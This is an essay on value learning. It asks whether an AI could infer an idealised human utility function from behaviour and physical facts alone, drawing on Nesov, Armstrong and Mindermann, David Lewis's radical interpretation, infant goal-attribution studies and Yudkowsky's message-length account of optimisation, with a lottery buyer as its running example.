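# Can an idealised human utility function be recovered from behaviour and facts alone?

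## The question and the ideas it needs

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research that studies how a machine could learn what people want without anyone having to write it all down. A recurring question is how much the machine must know about people before it begins. In September 2008, Vladimir Nesov posed an extreme form of this question in a comment on *Optimization*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008).

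Nesov asked whether an AI could capture "the idealized utility function of humans" from factual knowledge of the world alone. The AI would get no instructions about where in humans to look. It would search for a simple utility function underlying the facts, although Nesov granted that the human one would not be "remotely simple". Some months earlier he had thought this could work, but by September he thought the search needed at least some "anthropomorphic directions", a hint specific to humans that connects how people represent what is right to how the AI computes utility.

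One of his reasons was that an observer of people in their current circumstances can hardly tell what they pursue for its own sake from what they pursue for its effects. He also thought that nobody can start improving a person's wants step by step without knowing, at least roughly, which changes are improvements and whether they apply to the agent or, if nothing has yet marked out an agent, to the whole environment. He allowed that the hint might prove unnecessary, and that some mechanism might eventually "wash out" whatever safeguards the designers had put in. The starting point only has to be roughly right if later steps correct it, but it has to be right from the outset if every later step inherits its mistakes. None of the 45 comments under the post replies to him.

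### Utility, reward and planners

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are wanted more. Yudkowsky had set out the idea a year earlier in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, using the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. The outcome "sister lives" has utility 1 and "sister dies" has utility 0. The probability that she lives is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. An action's expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by each outcome's probability given that action, so it is 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for doing nothing.

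In this example, saving the sister is a terminal goal, something wanted for its own sake. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental goal, something wanted for what it leads to. Only the terminal goal appears in the utility function. The wish to give penicillin depends on the probabilities the sibling assigns to its effects. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the wish would vanish, but the utility function would stay the same. English uses "want" for both kinds of goal, and the essay argues that the brain does not clearly separate them either, which is why people cannot list their own terminal goals.

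Research on learning from behaviour mostly uses a step-by-step version of these ideas. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set it out as follows. A person in some state s takes an action a and moves with some probability to a new state. The reward function R(s, a) gives the worth of that step in itself, on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy π gives what the person does in every state. The value of a state is the total reward the person can expect from there onwards. For someone who cares only about what money will buy, holding a winning lottery ticket has no reward in itself, but it has high value because of the purchases it leads to.

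The planner p turns a person's reward function R into their policy π, so p(R) = π. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer R from behaviour. Since the planner is also unknown, the observer has to infer both p and R, and any pair that yields π fits the behaviour perfectly.

The idealised utility function describes what a person would want after correcting errors, learning more and reflecting. Nesov called it both "right" and "volition", a word from Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

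It is doubtful that people have a utility function. In the thread under *Optimization*, Lara Foster described a man who lives on the street, takes a job to become secure, finds security dull, and prefers the street again. She read this as a circular preference, which no utility function can represent because each option would need a higher number than the next. Nick Tarleton replied that the man judges at different times and in different circumstances, so his preferences are not really circular. Another commenter, Zubon, thought the man had wrongly forecast how security would feel. All three agree on what the man did but disagree about what he wants. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that one could build an insanely complex function to fit a person's preferences, but that there are endless other ways to model them, some less misleading. Nesov's question still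 stands, because he asked about the idealised function and reflection might remove the circles, though the idealising would then have more to do.

### Four tasks and a lottery ticket

An AI in the situation Nesov describes has to find the agent in the physical facts, separate the agent's goals from its errors and its ends from its means, and choose the direction in which to idealise. Nesov's comment touches on all of these except errors. A remark by the economist Robin Hanson, at the top of the same thread, bears on those. Hanson says that without a narrow enough prior (assumptions made in advance about which preferences are likely), any behaviour can be interpreted as pursuing some preference. That includes behaviour the person would call a mistake.

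A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the game, want the money, misjudge the odds, or have a habit he would drop on reflection. If he plays Mega Millions or Powerball, the two big multi-state games in the United States, his ticket costs two dollars, his chance of the jackpot is about one in 300 million, and the prizes are worth on average roughly 30 per cent of what he paid. These figures come from *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2023), which addresses a practical version of the same puzzle.

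Finding the agent is hard if the description can't use the word "man". A complete physical description of the shop lists particles and their motions, including those that make up the buyer, the till, the shopkeeper and a part of the state lottery. Nothing in that description marks one of these as the party whose wants count. The lottery also steers money, and it does so towards the treasury far more reliably than the buyer does towards himself. It is also unclear where an agent stops. Yudkowsky preferred to speak of "optimization processes" partly because producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. Another commenter asked how much of the universe one has to include before the power of such a process has a single value.

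Now suppose the AI has found the man and wants to separate his goals from his errors. Let q be his true chance of winning and m what the prize would be worth to him. If he has accurate beliefs and takes no pleasure in the game, a ticket is worth q·m to him. If he thinks his chance is q′, which is higher than q, he acts as if the ticket were worth q′·m. If he knows the odds but enjoys the prospect of winning, the ticket might be worth (1 + φ)·q·m, where φ measures the enjoyment. When q′ equals (1 + φ)·q, a man who overrates his chance and a man who enjoys the prospect of winning buy the same tickets at every price and for every size of prize. Lockwood and colleagues distinguish the "perceived utility" that a buyer acts on from the "normative utility" that a government ought to care about, and call the gap between them bias. This bias is (q′ − q)·m for the man who overrates his chance and zero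 for the man who enjoys the prospect of winning.

The difference is substantial in practice. From sales data and a survey, the same researchers estimate that buyers give the jackpot 221 times the weight its probability warrants, as if the chance were about one in 1.4 million. They attribute on average 30 per cent of the excess to bias. They could not have estimated that share from sales alone, so they used survey answers, 2,879 of them usable in the first round, about whether playing seems fun, whether people enjoy imagining a win, whether they feel they play too much, and how well they handle percentages and coin flips. They then chose a benchmark for an unbiased person: correct beliefs about returns, the best scores in the sample on financial and statistical questions, and no feeling of playing too much. Using regressions and this benchmark, they predict that Americans would spend 43 per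 cent less on lotteries without bias, though they warn that this is a statistical association and not a causal effect.

The benchmark is sensible, but it depends on the researchers' own decision to count enjoying the lottery as one of a person's goals and misjudging coin flips as an error. Nor do all the errors increase lottery spending. The average respondent thought that 29 per cent of lottery spending is returned in prizes, when the true share is 60 per cent, so correcting that belief alone would presumably lead people to buy more tickets.

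Even if the man made no errors, we would still need to separate his ends from his means. Every week his two dollars buy both a chance of money and an evening's daydream. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, writes that people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together in typical circumstances. Telling them apart requires some change in those circumstances. *Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries* (2014), a Cornell University study, used changes in poverty. If people bought tickets for entertainment, lottery sales should move with poverty much as cinema sales do. Instead, lottery sales rose with the poverty rate, while cinema sales showed no relation to it. The study takes this as support for desperation over fun as the motive. But poverty alters more than the need for money, and the comparison concerns populations rather than any one buyer. Lockwood and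 colleagues found only small effects of income itself. Asked what they would do if their income doubled, people expected on average to cut their lottery spending by 1.4 per cent. Money is also hardly the man's final end, since he may want it for the rent or to be rid of his boss.

Suppose, finally, that the AI knows that he enjoys the game and also overrates his chances, and must work out what he would want on reflection. If he learned the true odds, he might keep playing for fun, or he might stop enjoying it because the daydream depended on not thinking about the odds. With more self-control, he might quit before finding out whether the odds would spoil his fun. He might also learn that an extra 100,000 dollars of lottery winnings raises life satisfaction by an estimated 0.071 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and care less about the money. A friend could call any of these changes an improvement,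 but they need not leave him wanting the same things. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that learning helps people reach their terminal goals but also adds new ones and deletes old ones, which is one reason why a stone-age hunter-gatherer seems to have held very different values from ours.

### What a human-specific starting point could be

Nesov did not say what his "anthropomorphic directions" would contain. The least they could contain is a pointer to the humans, which identifies the physical objects that are the people in question. The AI would then have to find out what those people want.

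A prior over goals would go further. It would specify how likely different wants are in a human before anyone has observed a particular person. Yudkowsky hinted at such a prior when he told Hanson that things of the same class, such as several humans, often have similar preferences, though his general rule doesn't mention humans. That rule ascribes to a system the preferences that best shorten a description of events.

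A model of human error constrains the planner instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn people's systematic mistakes from their behaviour across many tasks, but still has to assume something about the planner. One of its algorithms nudges the inferred planner towards optimality, on the assumption that people roughly get what they want. Before any evidence is considered, that assumption favours the explanation that the lottery player plays for fun over the explanation that they are deluded.

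An AI uses a rule for idealising to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives the example "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". It also includes related rules for settling conflicts within one person, such as the rule that moral values outrank matters of taste.

People's own testimony is the remaining candidate. One can ask the man why he plays, or simulate a smarter version of him and ask that, which is how a commenter on *a brief tutorial on preferences in ai* understood extrapolated volition. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses something similar to testimony. It collects behaviour on tasks where the reward is known or somebody can label it, and trains a model to infer the reward from the behaviour. The information about what counts as a goal then comes from the labels.

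Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that cannot be learned from observation. Many are so familiar that nobody thinks to state them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* gives the example of someone red in the face and shouting insults. Any human bystander infers that the person is angry and that this is not a happy state of affairs. The paper concludes that listing all such assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

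This may also explain why the excess of possible preferences causes so little trouble in practice, which Hanson found interesting. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, and infer that humans must share normative assumptions. If so, reading other people's goals feels easy because the reader is human too and shares those assumptions, and an AI that starts from bare facts cannot count on sharing them.

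### Behaviour, policy and brains

Most work on inferring goals starts from behaviour, whereas Nesov allowed the AI all the facts, which is far more. An observer in the shop sees the man make one purchase a week. Someone who knew his whole policy would also know what he would do at any price, with any jackpot, and after any change in his income. Armstrong and Mindermann give their imaginary learner this whole policy, so it could learn nothing more by watching him. The policy even includes how he would answer a survey. His answer "I play for fun" is therefore more behaviour, and treating it as a report of his goals rather than an excuse requires an assumption about him.

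Knowledge of all the physical facts would include what happens in his brain. The deluded man and the cheerful man can make all the same purchases through different mental processes, and a complete brain scan would record the difference. A proof that behaviour underdetermines goals therefore does not by itself answer Nesov. The AI would still have to identify which neural activity is a belief about the odds and which is the pleasure of imagining a win, without any labels in the scan.

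## Lewis's problem of reading beliefs and desires off the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. The interpreter knows how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and how all these things depend on one another. Lewis called these facts P. From P, the interpreter must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

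Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the mental ones. The all-knowing interpreter is a device for posing that question, not a practical method. Lewis assumed that two Karls who matched in every physical respect could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. On that assumption, if P leaves two answers open, no further fact could make one of them correct.

Nesov's AI is in nearly the same position as Lewis's interpreter, but the interpreter's task is easier in two ways. The interpreter is given Karl as a single physical system, so it doesn't have to find the agent first. It may also use whatever people know about persons in general.

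### The six constraints

Lewis's interpreter infers the rest from P using common-sense platitudes about how beliefs, desires, words, sensations and actions are normally related. Lewis organised these platitudes into six principles and acknowledged that some might be redundant and others missing.

Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have had the highest expected utility among the things he could have done, given the beliefs and desires the interpreter ascribes to him. By "what his body does", Lewis means raw bodily movement, so P includes the path Karl's fingers follow but not the fact that he is signing a cheque, which is already an interpretation.

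Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire.

The other principles concern language. The Principle of Truthfulness ties meanings to a social convention. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, and should believe that the people he talks to want the same. The Principle of Generativity requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules. According to the Manifestation Principle, what Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has reason to deceive. The Triangle Principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether they are expressed in his language or the interpreter's.

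Lewis preferred that the interpreter first use rationalization and charity to fill in all of Karl's beliefs and desires, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only then work out what Karl's words mean. If Karl says that he plays the lottery for fun, the interpreter gives that statement no special authority at the start. Lewis also could not quite see how to state a version of the Manifestation Principle for desires, though he thought there should be one. The interpreter must therefore rely mostly on rationalization and charity to find out what Karl wants.

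### Why rationality leaves too many solutions

The philosopher Robert Williams gives a simple example in *Representational Scepticism* (2016). Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, which sends the notes flying up where he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich in a normal world and believes he lives in one. But suppose Karl believes that things behave normally only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, and that he wants to be rich in a world like that and doesn't care about riches in a normal one. Hitting the seesaw would be just as rational given those beliefs and desires.

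The strange belief and the strange desire cancel out. Suppose Karl gives a normal world a probability of 0.99 and a bubble world 0.01, and values riches in a normal world at 10 and everything else at 0. Hitting the seesaw is then worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he instead gives the bubble world a probability of 0.99 and values only riches there, at 10, hitting the seesaw is still worth 9.9.

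Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, sketched a proof that this trick works for everything Karl might do. Sort all possible worlds into classes, so that within a class Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. Let C(w) be the probability Karl gives to world w before any evidence comes in, and V(w) the value he puts on it. Each class c then has a total probability and an average value:

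C(c) = Σ C(w), and V(c) = Σ C(w)·V(w) / C(c), summing over the worlds w in c.

Karl's choices depend only on these totals and averages. New evidence rules out whole classes without changing the averages within the remaining ones. An interpreter can therefore swap the probabilities and values of two worlds in the same class without changing what Karl would do, whatever evidence he receives. Such swaps can turn any reasonable interpretation into a perverse one, including one on which Karl wants everything he never observes to be "horrendously nasty".

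Knowing Karl's whole policy does not help, because the proof already covers what he would do in every situation. Some theorems in decision theory recover a person's beliefs and desires from their choices, but they need choices between arbitrary states of affairs. Williams points out that people never face some of these choices, such as whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. He also found that Lewis's proof depends on a theory of rational choice that Lewis himself rejected, though Williams describes ways to extend the argument to rival theories.

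Karl makes no mistakes in either story about the seesaw. The ambiguity remains even if the interpreter knows that Karl is perfectly rational, and the possibility of error adds to it.

### Charity assumes that Karl is like us

The principle of charity is supposed to rule out the bubble. In its crude form, the interpreter attributes their own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other constraints allow. Lewis quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wanted to find the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards.

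Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for errors that Karl's life would explain. His improved version requires one way of learning from evidence that would produce roughly our beliefs from our life histories and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. It also requires one set of basic values that would yield roughly our desires given our beliefs and roughly Karl's desires given his. The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects how people reason and what they value, so Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

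The human-specific information enters with the word "our". Lewis anticipates the complaint that this is only our opinion of what Karl ought to want, and replies that we could hardly go by an opinion we don't hold. That reply is fair when one human interprets another, but an AI that starts from bare facts has no human values to attribute to Karl. If it attributed its own values to him, it would conclude that he wants roughly what it wants. To attribute human values, it would first need to know what they are, which is what it set out to discover. Lewis's principle of charity therefore contains an unstated prior over human goals.

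*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) adds another dependence on humans. Lewis had come to think that he should not interpret Karl in isolation. He compares Karl to a defective calculator of a mass-produced model. One of its hardware states counts as storing a particular number because that state stores that number in calculators of the same model generally, even if it does something else in the broken one. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that works as a desire for fame in most members of his kind. The interpreter then has to know which kind is relevant, and Lewis admits that there may be no clear answer. A compulsive gambler could be an exceptional human or a typical member of some narrower group, and the interpreter might assign him different desires in each case.

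Davidson used charity for the narrower problem of working out what a speaker's sentences mean, given which of them the speaker believes. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time, because detailed knowledge of the beliefs cannot be part of the evidence. To get started, the interpreter charitably assumes that most of what the speaker believes is true. Lewis thought that a method built on Davidson's gave too much weight to language and too little to what people do. In that method, the interpreter considers desires only near the end, after settling the beliefs and meanings.

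The two versions of charity treat error differently. Respondents in Lockwood and colleagues' lottery survey badly underestimated how much of the money is paid out in prizes. A crudely charitable interpreter would avoid ascribing that belief to them if possible. Lewis's improved version allows the interpreter to ascribe it, because someone who had never seen the figures would be expected to believe it. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects to Davidson that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds could not arise, which he finds absurd. He would first work out what people perceive and only then ascribe beliefs to them.

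### Could natural properties replace likeness to us?

Lewis's later addition to charity looks more promising for Nesov's original hope. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that this is a fact about the world rather than about human interests. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, illustrate this with negative charge, which Lewis would count as far more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis proposed that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is one on which people have beliefs and desires about the more natural properties. This would favour interpreting Karl as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life if he wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was.

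An AI could apply this preference without knowing anything about humans, and doing so might even help it find them. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that follows a few steps behind him. Unlike the chunk, Bruce has an edge where the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly, and he is much more of a centre of cause and effect. An AI looking for agents could use these differences to distinguish a body from its surroundings, but they would also pick out many things that have no desires.

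Naturalness helps much less in finding out what Karl wants. Lewis's examples of highly natural properties are unit charge and sphericality, and being rich, admired or on good terms with one's sister is much less natural. Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree and balances it against fit with behaviour, so he does not conclude that Karl must want the most natural properties. But the proof shows that a great many interpretations fit Karl's behaviour equally well, and favouring those that use more natural properties need not favour those that give him human concerns.

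Naturalness also doesn't distinguish good desires from bad ones. Suppose Karl has sensible beliefs, and thinks it 99 per cent likely that some strangers he will never hear of are doing well and 1 per cent likely that they are miserable. The average value of this class of worlds is 9.9 whether he values their welfare at 10 and their misery at 0, or their welfare at 0 and their misery at 990. He behaves the same way in both cases, and a desire that strangers suffer is about as natural, in Lewis's sense, as a desire that they thrive. Most people would rightly call the second Karl absurd, but only because they know what humans are like.

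Naturalness can remove the gerrymandered goals, but the AI would still need the rest of charity. Lewis does not claim that naturalness is enough. He says that charity will "impute other things as well" and leaves these aside. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that a preference for simple explanations does not supply them either.

### What charity has to contain

Williams has since tried to say what the rest is. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), which summarises his book of the same name, starts with perception and intention. The metal strip in a thermostat represents a temperature because its function is to bend in response to that temperature. Williams thinks that human perceptions get their content in roughly this way, from biological function, and he gives a parallel account of intentions. Beliefs and desires need something else, because a person can desire world peace and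 never get it even if nothing in their mind has gone wrong.

For these, Williams holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the person most rational. A rational person in his sense is consistent and also responds well to reasons, so the interpreter needs to know when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action. Williams treats these normative facts as additional to the physical facts. If he is right, the physical facts alone do not settle what Karl wants, and an AI would need to know the normative facts too.

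This also gives a reason for Lewis's preference for natural properties. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams argues that genuine explanations do not use bizarre properties. A person who used them to explain their observations would be responding badly to the evidence, so an interpretation that makes the person as rational as possible avoids them. But Williams does not claim to have a theory of rationality that would fit any mind. He notes that existing theories are designed for humans and often presuppose human ways of thinking. Interpreting an alien would require either an account of alien psychology and rationality or a theory free of such presuppositions, and neither is readily available.

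In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers thinks Williams asks for too much. People have little trouble imagining or interpreting an entirely amoral agent, and only a little more trouble with one who refuses to learn from experience. They find it much harder to imagine someone who rejects simple deductions or works against their own ends. Chalmers takes this as evidence that logic and means-end reasoning matter much more to interpretation than morality does.

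He also thinks that perception could remove the bubble. If Karl can see that two things are a metre apart, and his thoughts get the idea of a metre from his perceptions, then what he means by "200 metres away" is settled even if he can see only 100 metres. Williams replies that this may not work, because there is a deviant relation that matches real distance everywhere Karl and all his ancestors have been and differs from it elsewhere. Whatever in Karl's perception responds to distance will have responded equally well to the deviant relation, so its function may not determine which of the two it represents.

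Chalmers's example of an amoral agent is a good argument against building too much virtue into charity, because an interpreter who assumed that everyone loves the good would misread a swindler. But people usually imagine an amoral man as wanting money, comfort or revenge, so they may still be assuming that his ordinary desires resemble their own. And if Chalmers is right about perception, he has shown how to determine what Karl's thoughts are about, but not whether Karl would endorse his desires on reflection.

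None of this would have made Lewis give up. He accepted that some desires are indeterminate because no interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly, and suggested a compulsive thief's confused desires as a possible example. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". This is compatible with Nesov's suspicion, since the missing constraints may be facts about what humans are like.

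### How infants and adults do it

Infants solve a practical version of Lewis's problem before they can talk. According to *Shifting goals*, a study of how infants understand actions, by about six months they see a man's reach across a crowded counter as directed at the spoon he grasps. Researchers test what infants expect by measuring how long they look at an event, assuming that they look longer at what they did not expect.

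In a classic experiment of this kind from the 1990s, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it took the direct route. They seem to have expected it to keep its goal and reach it efficiently. A later study, *Better Together*, found a similar effect in 14-month-olds, who looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took a difficult route to its goal and for 8.1 seconds when it took an easy one (p = 0.018).

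Infants also use effort to work out how much an agent wants something. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes a study by Liu and colleagues (2017) in which 10-month-olds saw an agent that would climb a steep hill for one goal but not for another. The infants expected the agent to prefer the goal it had climbed for. This is close to the inference that Lewis's Rationalization Principle allows, and computer models of goal inference rest on the same idea. Such evidence can be hard to interpret. In the paper's own study, toddlers preferred agents who helped others with harder tasks, but the researchers could not tell whether the toddlers had considered only the difficulty of the task or had also inferred how much the climber being helped wanted to get up the hill.

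Infants may even take beliefs into account. In one experiment in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants watched rabbits each open one of two boxes after a toy had been moved from one box to the other. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, infants spent 58.2 per cent of their looking time on the rabbit that opened the box containing it. When the rabbits wrongly believed that the toy was still in its original box, infants spent 57.0 per cent on the rabbit that opened that box. The infants thus responded differently to the same action depending on what the rabbit believed. These preferences are small, however, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals are only 51.9 and 50.8 per cent.

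Some assumptions about goals go beyond efficiency. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that 9-month-olds expect an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal when new options appear, even though they have seen no evidence that it prefers that goal to the new options. The infants must therefore already assume that goals persist.

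None of this proves that the assumptions are innate, because a 9-month-old has already spent months watching people and reaching for things. *Shifting goals* cites evidence that infants' own experience of pursuing goals informs how they understand the goals of others. This suggests that learning contributes, but infants might still start with something, and they would need some way to connect their own reaching with somebody else's. The experiments also provide little evidence about charity towards values, because they show that infants expect agents to be efficient and persistent, which is compatible with almost any goal.

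The psychologist Joan Miller reported in 1984 that American adults tended to explain other people's behaviour by character, whereas Hindu adults in India referred more to circumstances. The difference was much smaller among eight-year-olds, the youngest children she studied, which suggests that people learn part of how they explain behaviour from those around them. It leaves open what they shared to begin with. The cultural difference also complicates Lewis's appeal to "our" opinion. Told about a man who buys a lottery ticket every week, one interpreter might see a reckless character and another a man with debts and a family to support, and both would be applying charity as they understand it.

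An AI could in principle learn such habits of explanation too, since they are facts about the world. But a child who learns them is human, has wants of its own, and hears from adults what other people want. Nesov's AI would first have to recognise which of the sounds those adults make are explanations, which is another instance of Lewis's problem.

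## Inferring goals by the shortest description

Lewis's interpreter needed an opinion about what Karl ought to want. Yudkowsky's *Optimization*, the post under which Nesov asked his question, gives a rule that seems to need no such opinion. An observer attributes preferences to a system when stating them shortens the description of what the system does. The observer could apply this rule to a person, a thermostat or a machine from another planet. Nesov's search for a simple utility function underlying the facts is closely related.

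### Optimisation in bits

The post begins with a way to measure how strongly a process steers the world. If n of the N possible outcomes rank at least as high in the process's preferences as the one it reached, the process has exerted log₂(N/n) bits of optimisation power. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them make a car, so its designers exerted many bits even though better cars are possible. Yudkowsky treats intelligence as a separate quantity, the optimisation power a process exerts relative to the resources it uses.

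This calculation presupposes a ranking. With an unfamiliar system, the observer has to infer the ranking from some of the evidence, use it to estimate the system's power, and use both to predict what happens next. The observer then judges the inference by whether it improves the predictions. Yudkowsky also puts this in terms of Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor. Imagine a sender who must transmit a full record of events to a receiver. An event to which the receiver gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to send, so better predictions make a shorter message. Describing the system's goals also takes bits, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the message by more.

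Suppose a room's temperature could be any of 32 whole degrees, all equally likely to a receiver who doesn't know the thermostat's goal. Each hourly reading then takes 5 bits to send. The thermostat keeps the room between 19 and 22 degrees, so a receiver who knows this goal needs only 2 bits to identify which of the four temperatures occurred. Suppose also that stating the goal takes 40 bits: 30 to explain keeping a temperature within limits, and 5 for each limit. After ten hours the message is 50 bits long without the goal and 60 with it. After a day it is 120 bits without the goal and 88 with it. Knowing the goal saves 3 bits per reading. The thermostat's optimisation power is also 3 bits per reading, because 4 of the 32 temperatures satisfy the goal. A sender who claimed the goal was to keep the room between 5 and 8 degrees would use the same 40 bits to state it but need more bits for every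 reading.

A deep cave also stays at a nearly constant temperature, and we can describe that without mentioning a goal. The thermostat differs because the room returns to about 20 degrees after someone opens a window or lights a fire. In the thread, Yudkowsky says an optimisation process squeezes the future into a particular region from many starting conditions, so its destination is simpler to understand than its path. Even so, "heater on below 19, off above 22" describes the thermostat about as briefly as its goal does. The case for describing a system by its goal is much stronger for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who knows it plays to win can predict the result of a game far more easily than the moves, and a description without goals would have to include something like its program.

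*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formal measure of machine intelligence based on the features that experts' informal definitions share. In the thread, Shane Legg pointed out a weakness in Yudkowsky's measure in bits: a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to hit if the whole space slopes towards it. For example, a marble released anywhere in a large bowl ends up at the bottom. Yudkowsky replied that people should not confuse the difficulty of a problem with the power exerted in solving it. Regulating one's heartbeat takes no effort, yet the brainstem and many gene networks constantly optimise it.

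That is a fair answer about power, but it makes human wants harder to find. Besides the lottery, an AI examining the shop would find several optimisers inside the man buying the ticket. The system that regulates his heartbeat may well shorten the description of his body more than his hopes for the jackpot do. Message length doesn't determine which of these systems has the preferences that count as his.

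### Hanson's objection and the reply

Hanson's objection to the rule was that, without a narrow enough prior, any behaviour optimises some preferences. For example, any system perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the actions it takes and 0 to everything else. By this construction, even a rock at the bottom of a lake would count as having a preference for lying there.

The message-length rule handles this trick well. A sender who states such a utility function has to spell out all the actions, so the message is no shorter than a list of them. If the sender already has a compact program that predicts the actions, adding "and the system wants to do what this program does" makes the message slightly longer without predicting anything more. Yudkowsky accordingly told Hanson that an observer should believe in preferences when they allow advance predictions, or at least make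 some outcomes more surprising than others.

Yudkowsky added that most things worth describing as optimisers keep their preferences for longer than the interval between observations. In the thermostat example, the sender describes the goal once and saves 3 bits every hour. If somebody reset the thermostat every three hours, each new pair of limits would take 10 bits to describe and save only 9. He argued that expecting preferences to be stable is enough of a prior to deal with aliens or evolution.

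Another commenter, Caledonian, objected that people already have complex models of what intelligent beings should prefer, based on their own preferences, and so must justify any restriction they place on what an alien or artificial mind might want. Yudkowsky's rule favours only brevity and stability, but it can still favour human goals, because the length of a description depends on the language. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is short in English and very long in a language that can mention only the positions of particles. Translating between languages adds a fixed length, which hardly matters when a goal saves millions of bits but can matter a great deal when two goals predict nearly the same events. In that case, a language with short names for human concerns would favour human goals.

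### Prediction and reflection

The reply to Hanson convincingly explains when goals help prediction, but Nesov wanted the idealised utility function, which is much harder to recover through prediction. "He buys one ticket a week" predicts most of the lottery player's purchases without mentioning a goal. Adding that he wants money may help predict that he buys more when the jackpot is large. Adding that he would give up the lottery if he thought about it for a year predicts nothing if he never does that thinking. It only lengthens the message, so a sender who follows the rule will leave it out.

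A utility function may not be the shortest description of a person. A model of someone's interests, habits and tolerances might predict their behaviour in fewer bits, and then the observer would have no reason under the rule to credit them with a utility function. The rule also lets the observer distinguish the man who overrates his chances from the man who enjoys the game only by which description is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann later formalised this difficulty as a theorem.

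An optimist can answer that the facts include far more than one man's purchases. Some people do reflect, quit, and say that they were stupid to play for so long. A description of all humanity might be shorter if it included a general account of how people change their minds, and an AI could use that account to predict what this man would say after a year's thought. But it could also predict what he would say after a year of drinking or of lottery advertising, and the message length gives it no reason to call one of these changes an improvement and the others damage.

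Alignment researchers have debated a more ambitious argument for optimism. Suppose humans met a species of intelligent, fully cooperative aliens with unfamiliar values and biases. Thousands of brilliant people working for generations would probably come to understand what the aliens valued. If they did the same with a second species and a third, the work would start to resemble the discovery of physical laws. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter computable hypotheses, already formalises that kind of discovery. On this argument, there is no obvious reason why a similar method could not exist for values. The alternative seems to be that only humans can know human values, and perhaps that nobody can know another person's.

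This is a good argument that values are discoverable, but a weaker argument that a formal rule can discover them from bare facts. Physicists can test a proposed law against new observations. An AI can test its predictions of what people will do in the same way, but if its method for extracting their values is wrong, later observations may not reveal the error. The researchers in the story also start with their own ideas of what it means to want something or make a mistake, and the aliens can tell them when they have misunderstood.

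### Cables from another world

Yudkowsky's own example shows how much an observer can learn about optimisation without learning the goal. In it, explorers find alien machinery in space, with cables carrying large currents. The cables are flexible, high-temperature superconductors, which makes them extremely good at moving electricity from where the aliens generate it to where they use it. The explorers can tell that a powerful optimisation process probably produced the cables, even if they have no idea what the electricity is for.

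They can do this because moving electricity efficiently helps with many final goals, which makes it what Yudkowsky calls a convergent instrumental value. If only one candidate material in a million carried current so well, the choice of material would represent about 20 bits of optimisation, whether the electricity ran a hospital or a weapons factory.

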